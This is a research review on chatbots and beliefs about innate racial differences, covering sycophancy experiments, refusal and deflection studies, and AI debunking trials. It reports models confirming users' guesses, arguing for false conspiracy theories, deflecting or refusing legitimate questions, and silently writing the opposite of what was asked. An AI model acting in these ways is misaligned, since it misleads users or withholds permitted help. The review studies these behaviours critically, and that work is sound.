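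Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, participants stated their guess, rated how likely it was to be right from 0 to 100, and received another example from GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the model chose its examples.

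| How the model chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as a model told to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random examples found the rule five times as often. In a fifth version, the model enthusiastically praised participants' thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule, so flattery did no obvious extra harm. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more. Rathje's team likewise traced the increase in certainty to the chatbot's one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment to its validation.

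People have little at stake in a rule about even numbers, and Batista and Griffiths point out that beliefs about politics or society may be harder to shift because people already hold them firmly. More people also dropped out before the final rating when the examples were random, so the fall of 56.8 points may be somewhat inaccurate, though it is too large to be due to dropout alone.

Other experiments tested a model that argues for a false belief. In 2026 Costello and colleagues had more than 2,700 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief about as much when arguing for the theory as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had similar effects. Participants also rated the model more favourably when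 it promoted the theory. But when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much less able to raise belief.

None of these experiments measured essentialism. Rathje and others measured attitudes and certainty, Cheng and others studied personal conflicts, Batista and Griffiths used a number puzzle, and Costello and others measured belief in conspiracies. A chatbot that agrees would probably also make someone surer that races differ by nature, because selective evidence should affect people in much the same way whatever the belief.

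An instruction to be accurate might protect users less from essentialist claims than from conspiracy theories. Most conspiracy theories are hard to argue for without inventing something, but a case for inborn racial differences can start from true statements. A chatbot could tell the user that there is a gap in average IQ scores, that IQ is heritable, and that the gap appeared among adopted children in Minnesota. If it left out the Flynn effect, the children's different ages at adoption, and the failed search for a genetic cause, it would support the user's claim without saying anything false.

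## When do models deflect or refuse, and what does that cost?

A model that avoids the subject can't build a one-sided case for inborn racial differences, but it also leaves the user's belief unchanged. In 2024, chatbots often avoided controversial subjects. Newer ones refuse much less often, though some still deflect in ways that are harder to notice.

### What deflection looks like

The replies below are invented. Each responds to the message "Some races are just born smarter. The IQ data prove it."

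| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't discuss this because it could encourage discrimination." |
| Stock remark | "Every culture has its own strengths, and diversity makes us all richer." |
| Reprimand | "That's a harmful stereotype. Please think about how your words affect others." |
| Change of subject | "Many pupils face racism at school. Would you like to read about that?" |
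| Neutrality | "People see this differently, and it's important to respect all views." |

The neutral reply may be the worst of these, because it presents a factual question as a matter of opinion. A user could easily take it as permission to keep believing the claim.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users see refusals, describes a subtler form of refusal called partial compliance. The model gives general information related to the request but leaves out the specifics and never says "I'm sorry". In reply to the message above, it might write two paragraphs on the history of intelligence testing without addressing whether the gap is inborn. The user may not notice that the model avoided the question, and software that counts refusals can miss it too.

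Chatbots' stock remarks sound alike partly because people wrote them. Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers* that companies hire workers to write example refusals and value statements for sensitive subjects. A chatbot's reply to a bigoted message often resembles these examples more than the model's initial training text.

### Refusals in 2024

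In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2024) gave seven freely downloadable models the openings of questions about 171 social groups, such as "Why are older women" or "What should Muslims", and let the models finish them. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase like "I'm sorry". By this measure, Llama-2 refused 72% of the prompts, Mistral 62% and Qwen1.5 40%. The other four models refused between 0% and 18%.

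Models didn't need to refuse this often to avoid writing abusive replies. Starling refused only 7% of the prompts, and a program that detects hateful language flagged none of its replies. But the replies were about fifteen words long, so they had little room for hateful language.

The refusals seemed to depend on particular words. "Gay" triggered them in several models, while "bisexual" and "asexual" rarely did. Falcon, which had a refusal rate of zero, often produced a stereotype and then apologised for it. It completed "Why do Black women" with "are so angry?" and then said that it couldn't respond to the prompt. Such replies weren't counted as refusals because the apology came too late.

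Leidinger and Rogers also removed the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat. Refusals then fell below 20% for almost every model and type of group, and Llama-2's hateful replies rose from 1 to 136. Mistral completed "Why do Black people" with a question about why they have "such low IQs". Safety training had apparently taught these models when to refuse without removing the stereotyped associations. The study measured stereotypes, and its prompts did not claim that any trait was inborn.

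Vicsek and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard in February 2024 with eight negative statements about gay people, such as that being gay is immoral or that gay people should not marry. Each statement had five versions. One gave no background, and in the other four the user said they lived in Russia, lived in Saudi Arabia, were an Orthodox Christian or were a conservative Muslim. The researchers sent every version to each chatbot ten times and sorted the words of the 800 replies by the kind of support they expressed.

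When the user gave no background, explicit support for LGBTQ people made up 54% of Bard's words but 14% of ChatGPT's. Another 36% of ChatGPT's words were general slogans about openness, remarks that opinions differ and calls to respect all opinions, compared with 6% of Bard's. When the researchers tried statements in favour of gay rights, ChatGPT again replied that it is important to respect diverse opinions, which suggests that it used the phrase largely regardless of what the user had said.

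When the user mentioned a religion, explicit support fell to about 28% of Bard's words and 8% of ChatGPT's. Both chatbots gave more neutral material instead, and support for the anti-gay opinion stayed below 2% of the words in every version. Neutrality is easier to defend here because most of the eight statements were moral or political.

Other research found that deflection varied with who was asking and whom the question was about. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information when the user's biography described someone young, female or Asian-American. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) reports that four of seven models hedged on human rights questions at different rates depending on which group the question named.

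### What changed by 2025

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression, has tested chatbots on lawful but controversial requests more than once. In the February 2024 round, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) found that six chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts. Inflection's Pi, for instance, said it couldn't take a stand on controversial historical or political issues.

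Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) ran a larger version in August and September 2025, giving eight models 64 prompts each. They asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 prompts and for a Facebook post taking a side in the other 40. The topics included systemic racism in the United States, transgender athletes and the origin of COVID-19. The table shows the share of prompts each model accepted and, where available, the overall share for the same company's 2024 model.

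| Model (2025) | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | All prompts in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
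| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

Google's and Anthropic's acceptance rates roughly doubled. Anthropic's model wrote none of the Facebook posts in 2024 and 58% in 2025. By then only the two Chinese models refused to set out arguments, and only on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre. Companies had been working to reduce refusals. Meta, for example, reported that its models' refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% to below 2% between two versions.

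The two rounds are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 set contained more prompts. The researchers also sent each prompt only once, in English. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

The test is also an imperfect guide to how models respond to essentialist claims. The researchers' example topics don't include inborn differences between groups. They also counted replies that contradicted the request as refusals, so a model asked to write a post making a false claim would have scored the same whether it explained why the claim was false or said "I can't help with that". A higher acceptance rate therefore means fewer refusals, but doesn't show that models correct false claims more often.

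Models still sometimes resist a request without saying so. In a companion chapter to the study by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton turned news headlines into questions and asked models to answer each one both "yes" and "no". They found no outright refusals. But when they asked for social media posts answering "no" on 19 issues, GPT and DeepSeek answered "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for "yes", they answered "no" 11% and 13% of the time, respectively. A user who gets the opposite of what they asked for, with no explanation, may well conclude that the model is trying to steer them.

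### Generics about social groups

Models can also deflect true statements. Zhu's (2026) case study of ChatGPT-3.5, *How should AI talk about us?*, found that the chatbot was inconsistent in hedging or refusing generics about social groups. It deflected some that describe well-documented social patterns, such as "women are more likely to get attacked while walking alone at night". Zhu considers this ethically dubious and argues that it also makes replies less accurate and can keep people from learning important truths about society.

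Generics may encourage essentialist thinking. If a company forbids them, its chatbot will struggle to describe discrimination, but allowing them freely may strengthen stereotypes. Replacing them with statistics requires figures that often don't exist, and putting "most" in front of the noun doesn't seem to make listeners less essentialist. Zhu finds significant tradeoffs in each of four approaches to improving how chatbots use social generics. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) similarly argues that reducing bias doesn't settle when knowledge about a group is relevant or how a model should express the variation within it.

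Zhu suggests letting chatbots use social generics if they clarify their scope and fungibility. Scope is how far the generalisation reaches, and fungibility is whether one member of the group can stand in for another. For Zhu's example "immigrants work low-wage jobs", a chatbot could say that in many countries immigrants are more likely than others to have such jobs, but that many are doctors or engineers, so you can't guess a person's job from the fact that they immigrated. Zhu proposes an "Interdisciplinary Expert-Driven Counterfactual Dialogue" to make descriptions of groups more accurate and responsible, with three complementary strategies for implementing it.

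Whether the sentence about women is true depends on the kind of violence it covers. Women are far more likely than men to be sexually assaulted, but crime surveys generally find that men are more often the victims of violence by strangers. A chatbot could therefore improve the sentence by qualifying it, but refusing to discuss it would help nobody.

Besides making Zhu's two clarifications, I would state the cause. Listeners tend to supply their own explanation for a generic claim, often something inherent in the group's members. A user who learns that employers often don't recognise foreign qualifications has less reason to think that immigrants are naturally suited to low-paid work.

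ChatGPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so newer models may behave differently. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, tested twelve models, most of them more recent, by asking them to rate generics. They compared the ratings with a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to people's judgments:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is how acceptable people find the generic, from −3 to 3. P is how common they think the property is in the group, from 0 to 100, and C is how strongly the property points to that group rather than others, from −3 to 3. Suppose people think 5% of mosquitoes carry malaria. If carrying malaria were no clue to whether an insect was a mosquito (C = 0), the formula would give "mosquitoes carry malaria" a score of about −1.6, and people would reject it. If it were a strong clue (C = 2), the score would be about 0.6, and they would accept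 it.

The models combined the two factors much as people do, though less clearly, and their judgments depended most on whether a statement was factually true. Like people, they favoured properties that are characteristic of a group over ones that are only common in it. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, even though most Canadians are. A model that rejects a generic for this reason should also state what is true of most members. Otherwise, a user who has seen the figures may think the model is denying them.

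Models seem much less cautious about generics that report scientific findings. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees. Some of the conclusions were generics, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". They also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

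On a five-point scale of how broadly the generics applied, psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points higher. ChatGPT-5 also rated the generics as more credible than laypeople did, by more than a point. When asked how best to report a finding, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose a bare generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose a bare generic 52% of the time.

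None of the 18 conclusions was about race. But if the pattern extends to group differences, a model that rejects "boys are good at maths" in conversation might accept much the same claim when it is written like the summary of a paper. Scientific racism is often written that way, so researchers should test this directly.

### When deflection makes sense

A model that refuses to answer avoids stating falsehoods. Google's search summary would have done less damage if it had declined to give an average IQ for Sierra Leone. Refusal also makes sense when someone asks for a racist leaflet to hand out, because other people will read it and the person asking hasn't shown any interest in whether it is true. Refusing can also keep a model from making a fringe claim look respectable, though that matters less in a private chat.

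These reasons are weaker when a user sincerely makes a claim and gives a reason for it. Even a model that might get the genetics wrong can explain that a gap in average scores doesn't show what caused it. If the model deflects instead, the user still believes both the claim and the supposed proof, and may take them to a website where people are willing to discuss them.

The user may also conclude that the model is hiding something. A commentator in The American Spectator, a conservative magazine, asked Microsoft's Copilot to list recent violent crimes by transgender people. Copilot gave no list and replied that transgender people are more likely to be victims of crime than perpetrators. The commentator treated this as a sign of possible bias. One opinion piece can't show how common that reaction is, but people who believe academics suppress the truth about race are likely to read a refusal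 the same way.

### How users react to refusals and lectures

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 replies to general-knowledge questions. Some replies were correct and others false, and most participants also saw refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent.

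Refusing some questions also didn't lead people to rate the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that always answered. So avoiding race in one conversation probably doesn't make people trust a chatbot more when it corrects a claim in another. But the system cited missing or conflicting information when it refused, and the researchers left out polarising subjects such as politics and religion. Nahar and colleagues cite a separate study by Pasch, which found that users rated refusals on ethical grounds substantially lower than ordinary replies.

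Users' reactions to a refusal depend partly on how the model refuses. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that explained the refusal or redirected them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) gives a similar account of the research. But user satisfaction is a poor guide to how a chatbot should respond to a false claim, because users also like being told they are right.

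Lecturing carries a different risk, which psychologists call reactance. People who feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose may hold on to their original choice more firmly. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) asked 158 people to imagine intending to do something inadvisable, such as eating a burger and fries or watering plants with a hose. A chatbot then responded in one of three styles. The direct version told them what not to do and what to do instead. The polite version suggested an alternative, often as a question. In the third version, the chatbot let slip its disapproval and then corrected itself.

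The direct version provoked the most resistance and was the least persuasive. The polite version was generally the most persuasive, but participants found it dull. The slips were in between in persuasiveness, and participants found them surprising and funny, though they also provoked some resistance. A chatbot probably shouldn't copy the slips when the subject is race, where a joke could easily go wrong.

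The participants only imagined these intentions, and the study was about everyday behaviour, not beliefs about groups. The direct chatbot also gave orders without evidence. Its failure is a reason to avoid replies such as "You should not say that about other races", but it doesn't show that people resist a plain statement of what is wrong with a claim. Researchers have to measure a belief before and after a reply to find out whether the reply changes it. At least one trial has done this with a model that called a belief dangerous without giving evidence.

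## Does correction with evidence by a model change the belief?

A model that gives evidence against a conspiracy theory usually weakens the belief, and does so much more than a model that only calls the belief dangerous. Most of what we know comes from debunking dialogues, conversations in which a model has instructions to argue a person out of a false belief with evidence. Researchers developed them for conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people. The trials offer some evidence about whether these dialogues would also work on the claim that some races are born smarter, but any answer is still partly a guess.

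### How a debunking dialogue works

The method comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), which reports on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants first described the theory in their own words and explained what evidence had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, and participants rated the sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

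A participant might have written that explosives must have brought down the Twin Towers because burning jet fuel can't melt steel. The model received this reason and the person's rating, along with instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. It could then reply that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts, which a general article on 9/11 theories might not mention. After three rounds, which took about eight minutes, participants rated the same sentence again. For comparison, the researchers randomly assigned other participants to talk to the model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

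In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more after the debunking dialogue than in the comparison group. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. When the first study's participants rated the sentence again ten days and two months later, their average belief had not risen again. The dialogue didn't measurably lower belief among the few people who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. That is reassuring, although they made up only about 1% of the sample.

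The paper also reports effect sizes of d = 1.15 and d = 0.79, which are very large for psychology. They are large partly because only people who rated their theory at 50 or above could take part, which kept the first ratings close together, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Since d is the fall divided by the standard deviation, a smaller spread makes the same fall look larger. The falls in points are a better guide. In the first study, 27% of participants were below the midpoint after the dialogue, compared with 2% of the comparison group, so nearly three-quarters of those who had the dialogue still did not think their theory was probably false.

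### Facts or rapport

The chatbot in these conversations is also polite and patient, and people might be persuaded by either quality. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. The table shows how far belief fell in the main versions of the first experiment, which had 1,290 participants.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
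|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| The model had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| The model had to keep its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Participants knew the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Participants thought they were in a debate | 11.9 points |
| The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the last version, in which the model gave no evidence, was clearly less effective than the standard one. The model still told people that their theory was false, but then turned to analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims and first responders. Another model rated its messages as warm as the standard ones, but they worked only about a third as well. The model that had to inform people was much less warm but worked just as well as the standard one.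 Rapport therefore can't be the main cause of the change in belief.

It may still help a bit, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, which is more than half the standard effect. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed logical argument and references to sources, so the result doesn't show which of these matters most.

Informing people worked as well as persuading them, which matters because ordinary chatbots have no instructions to change anyone's mind. Many users also read only one reply, so the effect of a single message matters too. In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, 11.8 points after a single message that addressed the person's own reasons, and 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the dialogue's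 effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 100%.

A general list of facts is a poor substitute for dialogue with a model. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants had a debunking dialogue, some read fifteen fact-checked points about the event, and others had an unrelated chat. The dialogue lowered belief by about seven points more than the unrelated chat in both experiments, and by about six points more than the list, so the list had almost no effect. The list couldn't respond to a person's own reasons, but its readers also had no conversation about the event, which may explain some of the difference.

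### What more facts cost in accuracy

If facts account for most of a correction's effect, a developer might tell a model to use more of them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each model argued for an assigned position, using one of eight strategies. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

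The extra facts were often wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, so a typical user would have seen nine or ten inaccurate ones. GPT-4.5 also became less accurate with the same instructions.

The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a version of Llama to make things up, it produced more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of ones it can state accurately and keeps making claims.

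The debunking dialogues of 2024 did much better. A professional fact-checker checked 128 claims from a selection of them and rated 127 true and one misleading. Writers have been rebutting conspiracy theories about the moon landing and the Kennedy assassination for decades, so GPT-4 Turbo had good material to draw on. Recent events are harder. In 34 of the conversations about Charlie Kirk, the model wrongly told people that he had not been murdered.

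Research on race and IQ lies somewhere in between. It is old and extensive but full of disputed figures. Shorter replies would leave less room for errors. In *Just the Facts*, a model that had to be brief made about 18 claims per conversation instead of about 26, and belief fell at least as far. At the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found, eight or nine fewer claims would reduce persuasion by about 2.5 points, too little for *Just the Facts* to detect. Even if brevity does make replies less persuasive, that seems worth accepting for a reply that the model can get right.

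### When people know the source is an AI

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) told some of its 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. The label made no significant difference to how much their beliefs changed. If AI persuaded people because they thought it was impartial, we would expect the AI label to have a larger effect. Only 45% of the expert group later described the speaker in a way that showed they thought it was human, but excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

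Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a different result in 554 British and American adults recruited for their negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory with a model labelled as either an AI or a person, such as a trainee journalist. Compared with an unrelated chat, belief fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and 13.8 points under the human one. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral.

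Health may be a more personal subject than the moon landing, and people may have become warier of AI between the two studies. But Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people who doubted they had been talking to a human. Those may have been the most suspicious participants, and the AI group had no equivalent exclusion, so the human label's advantage is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Both studies show that a correction can work when people know it comes from an AI.

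When the subject is race, users may be more worried about the model's politics. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that each immigrant with a job takes one from someone else. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. Those who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. Their beliefs still changed, but 28% less than those of participants who read no warning. Someone who already thinks that AI companies hide the truth about race is in a similar position to the participants who were warned.

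### The antisemitism trial

The trial that comes closest to studying essentialist claims concerns beliefs about Jews. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,432 American adults. About half (1,224) rated at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories above the midpoint of a 100-point scale. The theories included claims that families like the Rothschilds manipulate world events, that Israeli operatives carried out the 9/11 attacks, and that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated.

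These participants rated how favourably they saw Jews and ten other groups, then explained in their own words why they believed the theory they had rated highest. Their reasons varied widely. Among those who believed that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the make-up of America's population, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one person, so a prepared leaflet would have failed to address most of them.

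The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first had a debunking dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to make the strongest case it could in simple language, avoid flattery, and focus on facts rather than scolding. The second talked to Claude about the pros and cons of working from home. The third also discussed working from home with Claude, then read, without being given reasons, that an AI had evaluated their belief and concluded that it was a conspiracy theory, and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

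The table shows the effect of the debunking dialogue, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with each of the other two groups.

| Outcome | Compared with the unrelated chat | Compared with the bare warning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the theory as the participant had put it | −13.1 | −9.3 |
| Belief in the theory as the survey had put it | −11.7 | −9.1 |
| Favourability towards Jews, all participants | +1.0 (not significant) | +0.5 (not significant) |
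| Favourability towards Jews, the 266 who began below 50 | +7.3 | +6.1 |

The bare warning therefore lowered belief by only about four points. The fall in the second row matters because participants could have given up a detail of their own account and still believed the theory. The effect was about as large as in the 2024 studies of other conspiracy theories, so these beliefs' long history and connection with prejudice did not make them immune to evidence.

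Rabb and colleagues designed the warning to test for demand effects, which occur when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The warning made the purpose of the study obvious without giving any evidence. If participants had just been trying to please, their ratings should have fallen about as far as after the dialogue, but they did not fall that far. The test is imperfect because people who have just argued with a chatbot may feel more pressure to concede than people who have read a short message, and they also spent longer thinking about their theory. The version without evidence in *Just the Facts* is a stricter comparison in both respects because those participants had a whole conversation about their theory. Their belief fell by only 3.8 points.

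Favourability towards Jews did not rise overall. Most participants had not rated Jews unfavourably beforehand, even though they believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, so many had little dislike to reduce. Among the 266 who had rated Jews unfavourably, favourability rose by 7.3 points, which is the best evidence so far that a model can reduce prejudice by correcting a false belief.

Rabb and colleagues conclude that conspiracy beliefs help to cause the prejudice. That may be right, but one result doesn't fit this conclusion easily. The less participants liked Jews at the start, the less the dialogue changed their belief in the theory, yet favourability rose mainly among those who had begun unfavourable. This may be entirely because they had more room to improve. Claude's replies may also have contained sympathetic remarks about Jews that raised favourability directly.

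The dialogue was also somewhat less effective for the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in the six theories overall. A campaign against antisemitism would most want to reach these people.

About five weeks later, 896 participants rated everything again. Average belief in the dialogue group had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, then risen to 70.3. Most of the fall had lasted, but belief had also drifted down among people who had had no debunking, so the dialogue didn't cause all of it. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the immediate change remained, based on how well each person's change on the day predicted their change a month later. Costello, Rabb and colleagues, who used the same method, point out that it captures change from any source, not only the dialogue. A direct comparison of the groups also showed that the dialogue's effect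 on belief had lasted. It showed no lasting effect on favourability among people who had begun unfavourable, but there were so few of them that an effect could easily have been missed.

### How far the results carry over to essentialist claims

None of these trials measured essentialism. A participant could stop believing that Jewish families control world events and still think that Jews are cunning by nature. Searches found no trial in which a model corrected racial or gender essentialism and researchers then measured that belief.

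Some studies come close to testing whether a model's correction changes an essentialist belief. *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning* (Allaway, Taneja and colleagues, 2023) compared five kinds of reply to statements such as "liberals are stupid". The most popular kind extended the claim to other groups, as in "conservatives can also be stupid". But a popular reply doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind, and this one would be a poor answer to the message about race and IQ, because a user can agree that people of every race can be clever and still believe that one race is born cleverer on average. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* found that text from GPT-3.5 could strengthen, cancel or reverse people's gender-stereotyped judgments. But these were judgments within one task, and someone can judge a particular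 woman fairly while still believing that women in general are born a certain way.

The main reason for caution is that a conspiracy theory claims that certain events happened, while essentialism is a way of explaining a group. The claim that Israeli operatives carried out the 9/11 attacks can be checked against the extensive evidence investigators have gathered. The gap in average IQ scores between groups is real, so a model has to dispute the user's explanation for it rather than its existence.

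In the debunking dialogues in *Just the Facts*, messages that rebutted people's claims with evidence also tended to point out flaws in their reasoning and suggest other explanations. The model can also admit to gaps in the evidence and still persuade people. When Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran their first experiment, people knew little about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts than usual and more on the difference between an unanswered question and evidence of a plot, and belief in a plot still fell. A model that discusses race and IQ is in a similar position when it explains that researchers have looked for a genetic cause of the gap in scores without finding one.

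Beliefs that don't involve a conspiracy may be harder to change. Boissin and colleagues asked participants who reported no conspiracy theory for another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. Belief fell by 5 points in this group, compared with 10 among the conspiracy believers. The two groups consisted of different people, so the kind of belief may not explain the difference. Still, an essentialist claim about race has more in common with pseudoscience than with a conspiracy theory. The economic misconceptions that DiGiuseppe and Robison studied are also about how the world works, but they shifted considerably, by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Neither study had a group that discussed something unrelated, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

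A correction may also be too narrow. In the first study of 2024, average belief in a list of fifteen conspiracy theories fell by only about three points, far less than belief in the theory being discussed. If essentialist beliefs respond similarly, a user might accept that the IQ data don't prove an inborn difference but still attribute crime, performance in sport and the behaviour of the sexes to inborn traits. In a trial that measured only beliefs about IQ, this would count as a success.

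Finally, the researchers paid their participants, who had agreed to explain their beliefs in writing before the model replied. Chatbot users often give no reasons, so the model has less to respond to, and they aren't paid to stay if they dislike its first reply. Costello's team has put a version of its model online as DebunkBot, and Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that some teachers use it in class. People who seek out such a tool are presumably open to having their beliefs tested, but many others aren't, even when paid. In the experiment after the attempt on Trump's life, 32 people dropped out of the debunking group, compared with 3 from the unrelated-chat group, which was about half the size.

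## Does teaching people about human genetic variation weaken essentialist beliefs?

Education researchers have run several trials of biology lessons designed to counter racial essentialism. Unlike the trials of debunking dialogues, these measured essentialist beliefs directly, for example by asking students whether genes cause racial differences in academic ability. Some lessons weakened the belief a little, but a more common kind of genetics lesson strengthened it.

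### How a genetics lesson can strengthen the belief

When American genetics teachers mention race, they are usually explaining that a particular disease is more common in some groups, according to Brian Donovan's *Ending genetic essentialism through genetics education* (2022). The standard examples are sickle cell anaemia in African Americans and cystic fibrosis in European Americans. Donovan, who studies science teaching at the curriculum developer BSCS Science Learning, had earlier tested what students take from such lessons.

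*Learned inequality* (2017) reports an experiment in which 135 students in grades seven to nine read four lessons about skeletons and genetic diseases. Students were randomly assigned to read either a version that named races or one that left the racial terms out. Over three months, those who read the racial version came to see more genetic variation between races than the others did. They also came to believe more strongly that races differ in intelligence for genetic reasons, although the lessons were about bones and diseases. They became less interested in socialising with people of other races and less supportive of policies to reduce racial inequality in education.

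Donovan explained in The Independent's *School science textbooks make children more racially prejudiced, scientists find* that children hear that each group has its own special disease and conclude that everyone in the group must be the same. Phelan and others (2013) found that reading about race in news articles on genetics research could also make people more essentialist, even though the articles were not written to persuade them.

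A chatbot that has to mention sickle cell disease can add that most Black people don't carry the variant, and that malaria, rather than race, explains why it is more common in some populations.

### Lessons that show what the variation looks like

Donovan, Semmens and colleagues (2019) then tried to reverse the effect. *Towards a More Humane Genetics Education* reports three randomised trials of a lesson on how genetic variation is spread within and between races.

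The lesson first drew out the belief that races are uniform and separate, then confronted students with something that contradicted it. Next, students compared pie charts of the gene variants that different groups have at one place in the genome. In one invented set of charts, every group had the same five variants in equal shares. In a second invented set, everyone in a group had the same variant and no two groups shared one, which is how the data would look if essentialism were right. Students then saw real charts, in which the groups had mostly the same variants in different proportions, and had to argue which invented set these resembled more. The lesson explained the pattern only after students had made their arguments. It also suggested why people get it wrong (segregation, for instance, keeps them from seeing how much people in other groups vary) and asked students to criticise an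 essentialist argument by a made-up character.

In the first trial, 166 students in grades eight and nine spent five 45-minute classes on this material. The other two trials used a 45-minute computer version, one with 176 adults and the other with 721 high-school students. The comparison groups had lessons on climate change, which is also politically controversial and requires people to think about variation.

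The researchers asked students how much people differ genetically between races (B) and within them (W), then calculated B/(B + W) to measure how large students thought the differences between races were. A student who answered 30% for B and 50% for W would score 30/80, or 37.5%, which is close to the typical score before or without the lesson. The researchers treat 4.3% as the correct figure. The lesson lowered scores by d = 0.76 on average. Among the 721 high-school students, that works out to a fall from about 37% to roughly 15%, so the average student still greatly overestimated the difference after the lesson.

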